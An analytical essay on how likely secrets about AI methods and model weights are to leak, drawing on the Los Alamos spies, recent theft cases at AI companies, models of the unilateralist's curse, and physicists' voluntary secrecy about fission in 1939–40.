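Los Alamos is a more direct test, because historians have identified four people who spied there during the war: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. The laboratory opened in April 1943, about 2.4 years before the war ended. If it had 2,000 staff on average, they worked 4,800 person-years. Four spies in 4,800 person-years gives a *p* of about 0.0008, or one new spy a year for every 1,200 people.

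The staff number is the least reliable part of this estimate. It comes from Wellerstein's graph, which covers contractor employees and may leave out soldiers, including Greenglass and Seborer. The Army's technical detachment at Los Alamos had about 1,800 members by August 1945, so the peak was probably closer to 4,000. An average of 4,000 would halve the rate to 0.0004, but the true average was surely lower, since the laboratory started small and grew throughout the war.

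With only four cases, chance adds further uncertainty, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the estimate to two and a half times the estimate.

Even the lower figure, 0.0004, is about 100 times Grimes's lowest estimate of four in a million, and 0.0008 is about 200 times. Both are much closer to his FBI figure. If *p* at Los Alamos had equaled his lowest estimate, the chance of even one spy would have been only 2 percent.

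One reason for the gap is that Grimes measured how often secrets reach the public. Los Alamos did very well by that measure, since the public did not learn what the laboratory was making until the government announced it in August 1945. But a spy tells one foreign government, which has good reason to keep quiet. An AI company that worries about rivals should therefore give more weight to the Los Alamos rate than to Grimes's.

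The next table applies three values of *p* to an AI secret that must be kept for two years. Twenty holders is the limit RAND gives as an example for the number of people allowed to copy model weights, and 500 is a plausible number of researchers who know a method at one company.

| Holders | Grimes's lowest *p* | Grimes's FBI *p* | Los Alamos *p* (0.0008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02% | 1% | 3% |
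| 500 | 0.4% | 22% | 55% |
| 3,000 | 2% | 77% | 99% |
| 20,000 | 15% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The estimates of *p* differ by a factor of about 200, while the number of AI holders probably differs from the number of wartime nuclear holders by a much smaller factor. The size of the AI workforce matters, but how likely each person is to leak is far less certain and could matter much more.

### Leaks that nobody notices

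The Los Alamos rate, if calculated in 1990, would have included only half the spies. Klehr and Haynes (2019) explain in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* that the public knew only about Fuchs and Greenglass until 1995, when the US government released Soviet cables it had decrypted, which identified Hall.

Seborer took even longer to find. He was an Army technician who worked at Oak Ridge and then at Los Alamos, where he helped monitor the first atomic test. After the war the Navy hired him as an engineer and later considered him a security risk because of his communist associations, but nobody suspected him of spying. In 1951 he left the country with his brother, his brother's wife and her mother. They ended up in Moscow under the name Smith.

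In 1955, the FBI learned what he had done through an informant in the American Communist Party. A lawyer who had been the brothers' link to a Soviet contact wrote on a piece of paper that Oscar had handed over the formula for the atomic bomb, then burned the paper. The evidence stayed in the bureau's files for decades. Klehr and Haynes found it in a few dozen pages among tens of thousands that the FBI had released in 2011.

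Counts of spies can also be too high. In the early 1990s, memoirs by former Soviet intelligence officers described a Los Alamos spy called Perseus. According to Klehr and Haynes, Soviet and Russian intelligence invented him to draw attention away from Hall, who was still alive.

### What each leaker knew

The formula counts every leak as a complete loss of the secret, but some spies know much more than others. Seborer probably knew a lot about the circuit that fired the bomb's detonators, and something about measuring equipment. Fuchs, a senior theorist, had played a major part in developing the bomb and knew as much about it as anyone. After Seborer was discovered, The New York Times suggested that he had probably known more than the other three spies, but Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The story of Oscar Seborer* rejects this on the basis of the laboratory's classified records.

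Fuchs and Hall both gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Counting only these two halves the rate, to about 0.0004. But the smaller leaks still had value, because a government has to worry that stolen documents are fakes, and a second source makes them easier to trust.

To allow for compartmentalization, the formula should count only the people who know enough to do serious harm. Hagen makes the same point about the moon landing. He thinks faking it might have taken only a few hundred people, not NASA's entire workforce. With 300 people and Grimes's lowest *p*, his formula gives a 6 percent chance of exposure in fifty years.

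### People who differ, and people who influence each other

Holders differ in how likely they are to leak, but for a fixed group this hardly changes the result, because the chance of a leak depends almost entirely on the sum of the individual risks. A thousand people with a risk of 0.0001 each are about as likely to produce a leak as a group of ten people with a risk of 0.01 each and 990 with no risk.

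When a company shortens the list of holders, the effect on risk depends on who is removed. Cutting the number of holders in half cuts the risk in half only if those who leave are as risky, on average, as those who stay. In the group with ten risky people, removing 900 of the reliable ones would leave the risk unchanged, and the company would have to remove the ten to eliminate it.

People also influence each other. Greenglass began spying at the urging of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, and Seborer came from a family with several ties to Soviet intelligence. Sympathy for the Soviet Union, then an ally, was common among educated people. The four cases were therefore not independent, and a generation of scientists with different politics might have produced no spies or many more.

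Leaks cluster when they share a cause. Suppose that none of a company's 1,000 employees will leak unless it does something they find outrageous, in which case ten will. If the chance of that happening is 10 percent over ten years, the average is one leak per decade, the same as for 1,000 holders in the first table, but the chance of any leak is 10 percent instead of 63 percent. The formula overstates the risk in a decade when the company does nothing outrageous and greatly understates the number of leaks in a decade when it does.

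### Why a small group can have a higher rate

A foreign intelligence service will put more effort into each member of a small group that holds a valuable secret. Suppose the service can approach 20 people a year, and each approach has a one in 200 chance of success. It then recruits 0.1 people a year on average, whether the group has 200 members or 20,000. Suppose also that each member has a one in 100,000 chance each year of leaking for some other reason, such as carelessness or anger at an employer.

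| | 200 holders | 20,000 holders |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Other leaks per year | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Total per year | 0.102 | 0.3 |
| *p*, the total divided by the number of holders | 0.00051 | 0.000015 |

The small group leaks only a third as often as the large one, even though each of its members is 34 times as likely to leak. So the high rate at Los Alamos does not show that vetting made leaks more likely or that a bigger laboratory would have been safer. It would also be a mistake to apply that rate to every engineer who works on AI, since no intelligence service could approach them all.

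In the example, telling fewer people prevents most leaks caused by carelessness or anger, but the recruiters concentrate on the people who still know the secret. To stop them, the company has to make each recruitment attempt less likely to succeed, for instance through vetting, or make the holders hard to identify. Hiding the holders is difficult because many AI researchers list their employer and specialty in a public profile.

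Targeting doesn't explain every leak at Los Alamos, though. Hall sought out Soviet representatives himself. A very important secret can motivate people to volunteer as well as attract recruiters, and vetting did not stop either kind of spy.

### Thefts and leaks at AI companies

The clearest criminal case in AI is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. Starting in May 2022, he copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers. He pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. During this time, he took a senior post at one Chinese technology company and founded another.

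Google discovered the main uploads only at the end of 2023, about 19 months after they began. It found them by searching records of Ding's network activity after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

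xAI's case against Xuechen Li is a civil one. The company sued him in August 2025, a month before it sued OpenAI. It alleged that in July he had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot to a personal device, shortly before resigning to join OpenAI. xAI said that it found the copying when it reviewed its security logs, and that Li admitted taking files when it confronted him. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. When she later dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI, she did not decide whether Li had taken the files.

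The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights was different because it was public from the start. In February 2023 Meta announced this family of language models and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and people began copying them. Meta asked websites to remove the files but could not get them back. Nobody has publicly identified the person responsible, and no prosecution appears to have followed.

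Meta was already sending the weights to approved outsiders, so the leaker probably did not need to break into its computers. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access. In July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

At OpenAI, Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly tried to record conversations instead of taking files. Kanchwala (2026) describes the criminal complaint in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*. OpenAI's staff found the recorder on September 30, 2026. It had probably been behind a conference room television for about two days, hidden in toilet paper. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan was not authorized to attend those meetings.

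Investigators allege that he had earlier used a workplace tool to ask about executives' locations and calendars. They also say someone used an account linked to his spouse to ask a chatbot how to build a continuous audio recorder. On October 5 OpenAI's security staff found his bag with a second, similar recorder in it.

The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9. He faces up to five years in prison and is presumed innocent. Slashdot's *FBI Arrests Saudi OpenAI Employee For Planting Recording Device In Conference Room* (2026) quotes the bureau's director, Kash Patel, as saying the aim was to capture discussions of OpenAI's "super intelligence technology". OpenAI dismissed Alfozan. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and it is unclear whether anyone outside the company heard them.

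These four cases don't give a reliable rate. If the leading companies had 5,000 holders between them from 2022 through 2026, that would be 25,000 person-years, and *p* would be 0.00016, a fifth of the Los Alamos figure. But the number of holders is a guess and could easily be several times higher or lower. The LLaMA leaker may never have worked for an AI company. Two of the four cases are unproven allegations, and the alleged recording may have revealed nothing.

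The number of leaks is even less certain. Companies often deal with leakers privately, and the public hears mainly about cases that reach a court or a newspaper. Ding uploaded files to an account that investigators could find, Li allegedly left traces in security logs, and the recorder was a physical object in a room. A researcher who memorizes a method and describes it to a new employer leaves no such evidence.

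The AI count is also very recent. A similar calculation for Los Alamos in the spring of 1948, five years after the laboratory opened, would have given a rate of zero, because the US government had not yet identified any of the four spies.

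## The unilateralist's curse: when any one holder can publish

Theodore Hall thought he was making the world safer when he gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Most of his colleagues at Los Alamos evidently disagreed, but he could pass on the design without their consent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that a group of well-meaning people in this position will act too often, even if none of them is biased. They compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the bidder who values an item most highly wins it and has probably overestimated its worth. Similarly, if any one of many people can publish a secret, whoever values publication most highly will decide for everyone.

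One of their examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859 so he could hunt them. Many other people could have imported rabbits earlier. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but they multiplied until they ruined large areas of farmland.

### The model

Suppose *N* people know a method for training AI models. Publishing it has a true value *V* to the world, which is negative if publication does more harm than good. Nobody knows *V*. Each person's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and they publish if their estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

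Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a holder's error is no greater than *x*. A holder stays silent if the error is no greater than −*V*, which has probability *F*(−*V*). All *N* holders stay silent with probability *F*(−*V*)^*N*, so the chance that somebody publishes is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that *V* is measured in units of a typical error. If *V* is −3, a holder must overestimate the value by more than three standard deviations to publish, which about one holder in 740 will do. The table shows how the risk grows with the number of holders.

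| True value *V* | 10 holders | 100 holders | 1,000 holders | 10,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 82% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| −2 | 21% | 90% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| −3 | 1.3% | 13% | 74% | over 99.99% |
| −4 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 27% |

Someone will probably publish a mildly harmful method even if few people know it. When *V* is −1, four holders are enough to make the risk of publication about 50 percent. A method whose harm is large compared with people's errors in judging it may stay secret even among thousands.

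The formula has the same form as the one for leaks, but here the risk per person depends heavily on how well people judge. If the 1,000 holders in the third row made errors 25 percent smaller, the risk would fall from 74 percent to 3 percent. A company would have to cut the number of holders to about 23 to get the same result.

That comparison assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Real groups may include a few people with unusually bad judgment. If one holder in 100 makes errors three times as large as everyone else's, the risk for 100 holders in the third row rises from 13 to 25 percent.

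In the model, each decision is also final, but in practice silence is easier to reverse than publication. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium might make an enormously powerful explosion possible, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues in Britain. A holder who stays silent this year may reconsider next year, which gives the group more chances to make a mistake.

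Publishing model weights may be impossible to undo. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if a dangerous model is small enough to run on computers that nobody monitors, authorities probably could not stop people from using it once it was public. If the weights had been shared only with a small group, authorities might still contain them, but could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy.

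### Leaks, races and vetoes

A leaker breaks the rules, perhaps for money or through carelessness, but someone who decides alone to publish may break none, like a professor who discovers a method independently and posts it online. The two overlap when a person leaks a secret on principle, as Hall did.

The curse also differs from a race. Two companies may both know that releasing an AI model is bad for the world, and each may release it anyway to avoid losing customers to the other. The holders in the curse gain nothing for themselves by publishing. If they all learned the true value of publication, they would stay silent when it was harmful, whereas the racing companies would still release their models and a spy would still sell the secret.

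The same problem occurs in reverse when any one person can block a useful step. If declassifying a document has a value of +3 and each of 1,000 people can veto it, there is a 74 percent chance that at least one of them will wrongly block it. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A government that lets many officials veto publication will therefore keep too much secret, even if they are all honest and competent.

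### What the holders can do about it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should do so less often, until the group is no longer biased toward acting. They describe several ways to do this, and the next table applies some of them to five holders of a harmful method (value −1) and five holders of a useful one (value +1).

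| Rule | Harmful method comes out | Useful method comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 58% | 99.99% |
| One person decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| The five combine their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Letting even an arbitrarily chosen person decide for the group (the philosophers' example is the tallest) helps a lot, because the group then has one chance to make a mistake instead of five. Voting and combining estimates work much better, because one person's optimism can cancel another's pessimism. Requiring everyone to agree prevents nearly all harmful publications but also blocks more than half of the useful ones.

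*Against Multilateralism* (2019) objects that requiring consensus makes every action harder, since people must spend time deliberating and may fail to agree, whereas a law hinders only the actions it forbids. The objection is strong in AI, where most papers are harmless. But legislators would have to define the harmful publications in advance.

To vote or combine their estimates, the holders must know who the others are and be able to talk to them, which secrecy may make impossible. If a researcher at OpenAI asks someone at Google DeepMind whether a particular method is too dangerous to publish, she reveals the method. She also may not know whether anyone there has discovered it.

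A law or an official decision can work among strangers, but only if it binds all of them. If each country decides for itself, the country that views publication most favorably will decide for the world. Bostrom and colleagues point out that obeying national law would then only move the problem from individuals to nations.

Holders who can't contact each other can still be more careful, for example by imagining a vote among everyone who could publish and publishing only if the majority would probably approve. This requires a fair idea of what the others think, but people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

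Holders can also require a higher estimate before they publish. If the true values of different methods also follow a bell curve around zero, with the same spread as the errors, the best threshold is 0.54 for two holders and 1 for four. When four holders use a threshold of 1, the risk that at least one publishes a method worth −1 falls from 50 to 9 percent, and a method worth +1 is still published 94 percent of the time.

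The best threshold rises slowly after that, to roughly 2.5 for 100 holders, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.8 for 10,000. A researcher can therefore choose a sensible threshold with only a vague idea of how many other people know a method.

However, the others have to be careful too. Suppose 990 of 1,000 holders use a threshold of 3.2 and the other ten publish whenever their estimate is above zero. If the method is worth −1, there is about a 1 percent chance that at least one of the 990 careful holders publishes it, and an 82 percent chance that at least one of the other ten does.

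Holders can also reduce their errors by asking critics to look for flaws in their reasoning. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, gives an example with ten organizations that each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly favoring a harmful campaign, so the chance that all ten refrain is about 35 percent. If criticism from inside and outside cut each organization's error rate to 3 percent, that chance would rise to about 74 percent. But outside critics have to know about the plan, so someone holding a secret may have to rely on colleagues who already know it.

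### Holders who allow for the curse

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that fully rational holders would not always publish when their own estimate was positive. The essay applies a 1998 analysis of jury voting by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer.

Suppose 15 researchers know a method that is equally likely to be useful or harmful, and each one's impression of it is right 75 percent of the time. One of them thinks it is useful and is deciding whether to publish. Her choice matters only if the other 14 stay silent, since otherwise the method comes out anyway. If the others follow their own impressions, their silence means that all 14 think the method is harmful. The chance that she is right and they are all wrong is about one in 1.6 million, so she should stay silent.

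But the others can reason the same way. If they all stay silent whatever they think, she learns nothing about the method from their silence, so she should trust her own impression and publish. Neither always publishing on a good impression nor never publishing is stable. In one stable solution, each researcher with a good impression publishes with a probability of about 15 percent.

The group does much better this way than if everyone follows their own impression. A harmful method gets published about 43 percent of the time instead of 99 percent, but a useful method stays secret about 18 percent of the time. As the number of researchers grows without limit, the 43 and 18 percent rates move only to 42 and 19 percent.

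If people behave this way, the claim that a vast community must eventually publish everything is seriously weakened. But a 42 percent risk is still high, while a majority vote among the 15 researchers would be wrong only about 2 percent of the time. Requiring researchers to be 70 percent sure before publishing can cut the risk in a very large group to about 12 percent, but about 69 percent of useful methods would stay secret.

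Bostrom and colleagues had already accepted that sufficiently rational people could manage the curse without communicating, but they doubted that real people could do the calculation or express the value of a real publication as a single number.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites some evidence on the other side: an experiment in which individual jurors did seem to consider when their vote would matter, and a study of federal auctions in which companies bid very rationally. But a company that bids in many auctions finds out when it has paid too much. A researcher may decide only once whether to publish a dangerous method, and might never learn whether publishing it was a mistake.

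### What people do in experiments

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested this more directly in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with 847. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges considered imaginary situations in which they could act alone. In others, members of the public played games for small sums. Everyone who could act had the same goal but different information.

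Participants usually acted too often. Many acted when their own evidence only slightly favored it, even though others might know more. Their dislike of being solely responsible for a bad outcome partly offset this, and sometimes led them to hold back when acting looked like the better choice. This reluctance reduced the problem when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, describes and simulates one of the games. A prize of one cent or one dollar is in box A or box B, with equal probability. The group must open box B if any member chooses it, and otherwise opens box A. Each member gets a private clue that points to one of the boxes and is between 51 and 100 percent reliable. Before seeing the clue, each member decides how reliable it must be to justify choosing B.

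| Group size | Reliability players demanded, one-cent prize | Best reliability to demand |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 76% | about 75% |
| 10 | about 76% | about 90% |
| 40 | about 77% | about 96% |

These figures come from curves that Baldava fitted to the results, so they are approximate. Players in groups of three were about as careful as they should have been, but players in larger groups hardly changed how careful they were. Raising the prize to one dollar added about four percentage points to the reliability they demanded.

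If all 40 members of a group demanded 77 percent, they would wrongly open box B about 90 percent of the time when the prize was in A. If they all demanded 96 percent, they would make that mistake only about 8 percent of the time, and would still find the prize about 98 percent of the time when it was in B, because with 40 clues at least one is likely to be very reliable. Extra caution therefore makes a large group only slightly more likely to miss the prize.

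A decision about a dollar in a box is a poor substitute for one that could affect the whole world, and people may be more careful when the danger is real. But the games show that the curse can arise even when people aren't seeking fame or money for themselves. Caviola, one of the researchers, lists the study under a newer subtitle that attributes unilateral decisions to failures of reasoning.

The results also suggest that a small community has two advantages. It has fewer people who might make a mistake, and each of them may be more careful because they would clearly be to blame.

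### When holders share their evidence

The formula assumes that the holders' errors are independent. Researchers read the same papers, attend the same conferences and often learned from the same teachers, so they tend to make similar mistakes.

Suppose half of the variance in the holders' errors comes from evidence they share. With a true value of −3, the risk that at least one of 1,000 holders publishes falls from 74 percent to about 17 percent, the same as for about 140 independent holders. With 10,000 holders the risk is about 35 percent, the same as for about 320 independent ones. So if researchers think alike, multiplying their number by ten may do much less harm than the simple formula suggests.

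Shared errors also make a vote less useful, because if everybody relies on the same mistaken study, the majority will be wrong. A comment in the discussion of *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a guru whose followers make up 90 percent of the population. An action the guru approves looks like a collective choice, although it rests on one person's opinion. If the remaining 10 percent follow many different teachers and all disagree with the guru, their agreement may be better evidence. Another comment recommends that people form their views independently but act together.

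### When it is right to disclose alone

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who defied the majority have done a great deal of good. It mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. It also argues that punishment, loyalty and fear of standing out already discourage people from acting alone, so a rule favoring conformity would slow progress further.

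Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst with a high-level clearance, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, though most people with the same access would presumably have voted against doing so. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also admitted that their principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing for their argument.

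They reply that people may remember lone successes better than lone failures, and that the people able to disclose something may not be the right group to ask. Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the American public. They also think the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting people's excessive respect for authority. If so, removing only the curse could leave a society worse off.

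The draft adds that conformity can help powerful groups do harm. For example, society benefits if any boss of a crime syndicate may leave whenever he thinks best, because that makes the syndicate weaker.

Suppose an AI company conceals that its model has a dangerous fault. Employees who know about it may stay silent to protect their jobs, so their silence is weak evidence that disclosure would be harmful. An employee can also usually report the fault without explaining how to train the model. The curse is therefore a much better reason to be cautious about publishing a dangerous method than about reporting misconduct.

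*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution. It argues that people already understand the danger and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor part of it. This argument is more plausible for a bomb design than for a training method, because AI researchers disagree widely about which methods are dangerous.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often correct individual mistakes in practice. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to detect such effects. He thinks the curse matters more for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities, and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories.

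### How clearance changes the risk

Clearance limits the number of people who can publish a bomb design. If the design has a value of −3, cutting the number of holders from 1,000 to 100 lowers the risk of publication from 74 to 13 percent. Vetting may also help by excluding people with very poor judgment, since even a few of them can add a lot to that risk.

Punishment can reduce the risk more than a tenfold cut in the number of holders. Suppose the prospect of prison makes holders publish only if they estimate the value at more than 1. The risk with 1,000 holders then falls to 3 percent. But punishment also discourages people like Ellsberg from disclosing things the public ought to know.

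A bomb design is also more obviously dangerous than most AI methods. If its value is −5, the chance that at least one of 1,000 holders publishes it is only about 0.03 percent, even if none of them faces punishment. For an AI method with a value of −1, the chance is 82 percent with just ten holders. So if nuclear scientists publish fewer secrets than AI researchers, the smaller size of their community may not be the reason.

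Selecting people by their associations and loyalty can also make those who hold a secret think alike, and the Oppenheimer hearing discouraged open disagreement. A group chosen this way may be less likely to include someone who publishes without the others' agreement. But it may also agree too easily to keep information secret, with no member willing to challenge the decision.

Even then, the government controls only the holders it knows about. Bostrom and colleagues use the *Progressive* case as an example of the curse. They write that probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four had decided not to reveal it. Howard Morland worked it out and decided to publish, and the injunction against the magazine stopped only one potential publisher. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to tell whether publication was a mistake.

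### Who decides at an AI company

In the formula, *N* is the number of people or organizations that can each decide to publish, which may be much smaller than the number who know the secret. For example, a team of scientists synthesized horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, and published their work, though others might have refrained for fear of helping someone make a biological weapon. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the curse. The scientists decided jointly, so the team counts as one toward *N*, regardless of its size.

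A company's management normally decides whether to release model weights. If ten companies had equally capable models and each independently judged whether to release its own, *N* would be ten, and the risk would be 1.3 percent at a value of −3 and 82 percent at a value of −1.

Unlike the holders in the model, companies may profit from a release. Armstrong thinks large technology companies should be particularly careful with innovations that could become popular before governments can regulate them. But commercial pressure can lead a company to release an AI model even when its managers think the release is bad for the world, and better judgment would not prevent that.

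A company can also choose something between secrecy and full release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models an AI company that can give defenders a new model before attackers get it. Defenders can then start to protect themselves while attackers still have to work with the previous model. This reduces the harm from misjudging the new model's dangers, but only if the company keeps the weights secure while defenders prepare.

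The effect of one company withholding a model depends on who else might make it available. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes several ways this could happen, including leaks, theft, independent development and release by foreign developers. Even if managers at nine companies are careful, a tenth company can still release a similar model.

Employees who can copy the weights could also publish them against the company's wishes. With 20 such people, the risk of publication at a value of −3 is 2.7 percent, before allowing for any penalty. If copying takes two people, the weights are published only if two of them make the same mistake and find each other, so the risk is at most about 0.03 percent. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes this milder version of the curse, in which two or more people must act together. Anthropic's two-person rule for access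 to weights requires such cooperation, which is an advantage over simply shortening the list of people with access.

No such rule can protect an idea, because any one person who remembers it can publish it. The company may have decided to keep a training method secret, but any researcher who knows the method can still decide to publish it, and so can academics who discover it independently.

Suppose 3,000 employees at several companies know a method with a value of −3, and the threat of a lawsuit or dismissal makes them publish only if they estimate its value at more than 1. Suppose also that 300 academics have discovered the method and face no penalty for publishing it.

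| Group | Number | Chance that somebody in it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company employees | 3,000 | 9% |
| Academics | 300 | 33% |

The academics are the larger risk, although there are only a tenth as many. They may also benefit from publishing, since science rewards being first. If that reward is worth as much to them as one unit of social value, the chance that at least one of the 300 publishes rises to over 99 percent. That is no longer a pure case of the curse, because self-interest affects their decision.

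A company that tightened control over its own employees would therefore do little to prevent publication unless it could also persuade the outsiders to stay silent.

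## Voluntary silence among researchers without clearances

Physicists tried to persuade each other to stay silent about uranium before any government asked them to. In early 1939, no law stopped scientists in New York or Paris from publishing what they knew. Enrico Fermi later remarked that nuclear secrecy "was started by physicists", not by generals or security officers, and that Leo Szilard was mostly responsible. Mark and Scher quote the remark in their study of AI law. The first agreement collapsed within weeks, but a second one in 1940 worked.

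### Szilard's appeal

Szilard had worried about the problem since 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Weart, describes a scheme Szilard suggested in Britain in 1935, under which nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only with each other. The leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and they suspected him of wanting money because he had taken out a patent.

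News of fission reached New York in January 1939. If a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons, they could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. Szilard, who had no job at the time, asked Fermi to keep the work at Columbia University secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and preparing for it.

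On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mainly about a job for another refugee. He said he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. The French therefore knew they had competitors and had no reason to think those competitors would withhold results. No cable came, and in March the French team announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

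The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to wait. When they heard about the French announcement, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases.

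Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris on March 31 with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

The plan had a lot of support. Two prominent British physicists backed it and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group in Washington that had also seen neutrons from uranium promised to withhold future papers. John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review* and handled nearly all important American physics papers, joined too. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he went along.

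### Joliot's refusal

Joliot's team replied around April 5 that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard cabled back that the work concerned a harmless side effect, a few delayed neutrons that could not sustain a chain reaction, but Joliot answered that he would publish.

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official 1945 account for the US government, attributes the French refusal to a single letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart, who had access to the physicists' papers and recollections, finds several more reasons. The French disliked secrecy on principle. They also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with only loose ties to Columbia. If others published first,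 the French might lose funding for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands.

Only part of this fits the unilateralist's curse, since the French also feared losing a race for credit and money. A well-known physicist might have persuaded them that others would hold back too. Weart thinks they would have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them about it.

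On April 22 *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German physicists wrote to two ministries in Berlin. By then Columbia had given up on secrecy and asked the *Physical Review* to print its papers.

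### Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. In an interview on the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II* page, Joliot's colleague Lew Kowarski described the earlier period as "a kind of collaboration by publication" with Fermi. American physicists kept publishing because their country was neutral. Szilard wanted the government's uranium committee to act, but at its meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

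A few researchers were already withholding results. In February, Szilard had withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. That spring, Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow them down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked too.

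German scientists later measured the same quantity, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The effect is uncertain, though, because the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle worked out that impurities were the problem, and the army decided that sufficiently pure carbon would cost too much.

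This piecemeal restraint depended on authors recognizing which results were dangerous. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. But on June 15 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had not connected their work with fission, published their discovery of neptunium, the first step in that process.

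Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, solved this problem by going to the journals. He proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, in April 1940 according to Smyth and around the beginning of June according to Weart. It worked like this:

1. An editor who was unsure about a paper sent it to Breit.
2. Breit usually circulated it to the other five members of his subcommittee on uranium.
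3. He told the editor whether to print it.
4. If the answer was no, only a limited number of researchers could read the paper.
5. Breit expected to publish it eventually, with its original date and an acknowledgment of the author's public spirit.

Weart writes that within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American journals published on fission. Smyth praises the scientists' "complete cooperation" and stresses that the arrangement was purely voluntary. Journals sent the committee fewer and fewer papers as physicists moved into war work.

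At least some authors got the promised credit. In *Secrets*, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein gives the example of Glenn Seaborg's group, which submitted two letters about the discovery of plutonium. The journal printed them in 1946 with the date it had received them and a note that the authors had voluntarily withheld them.

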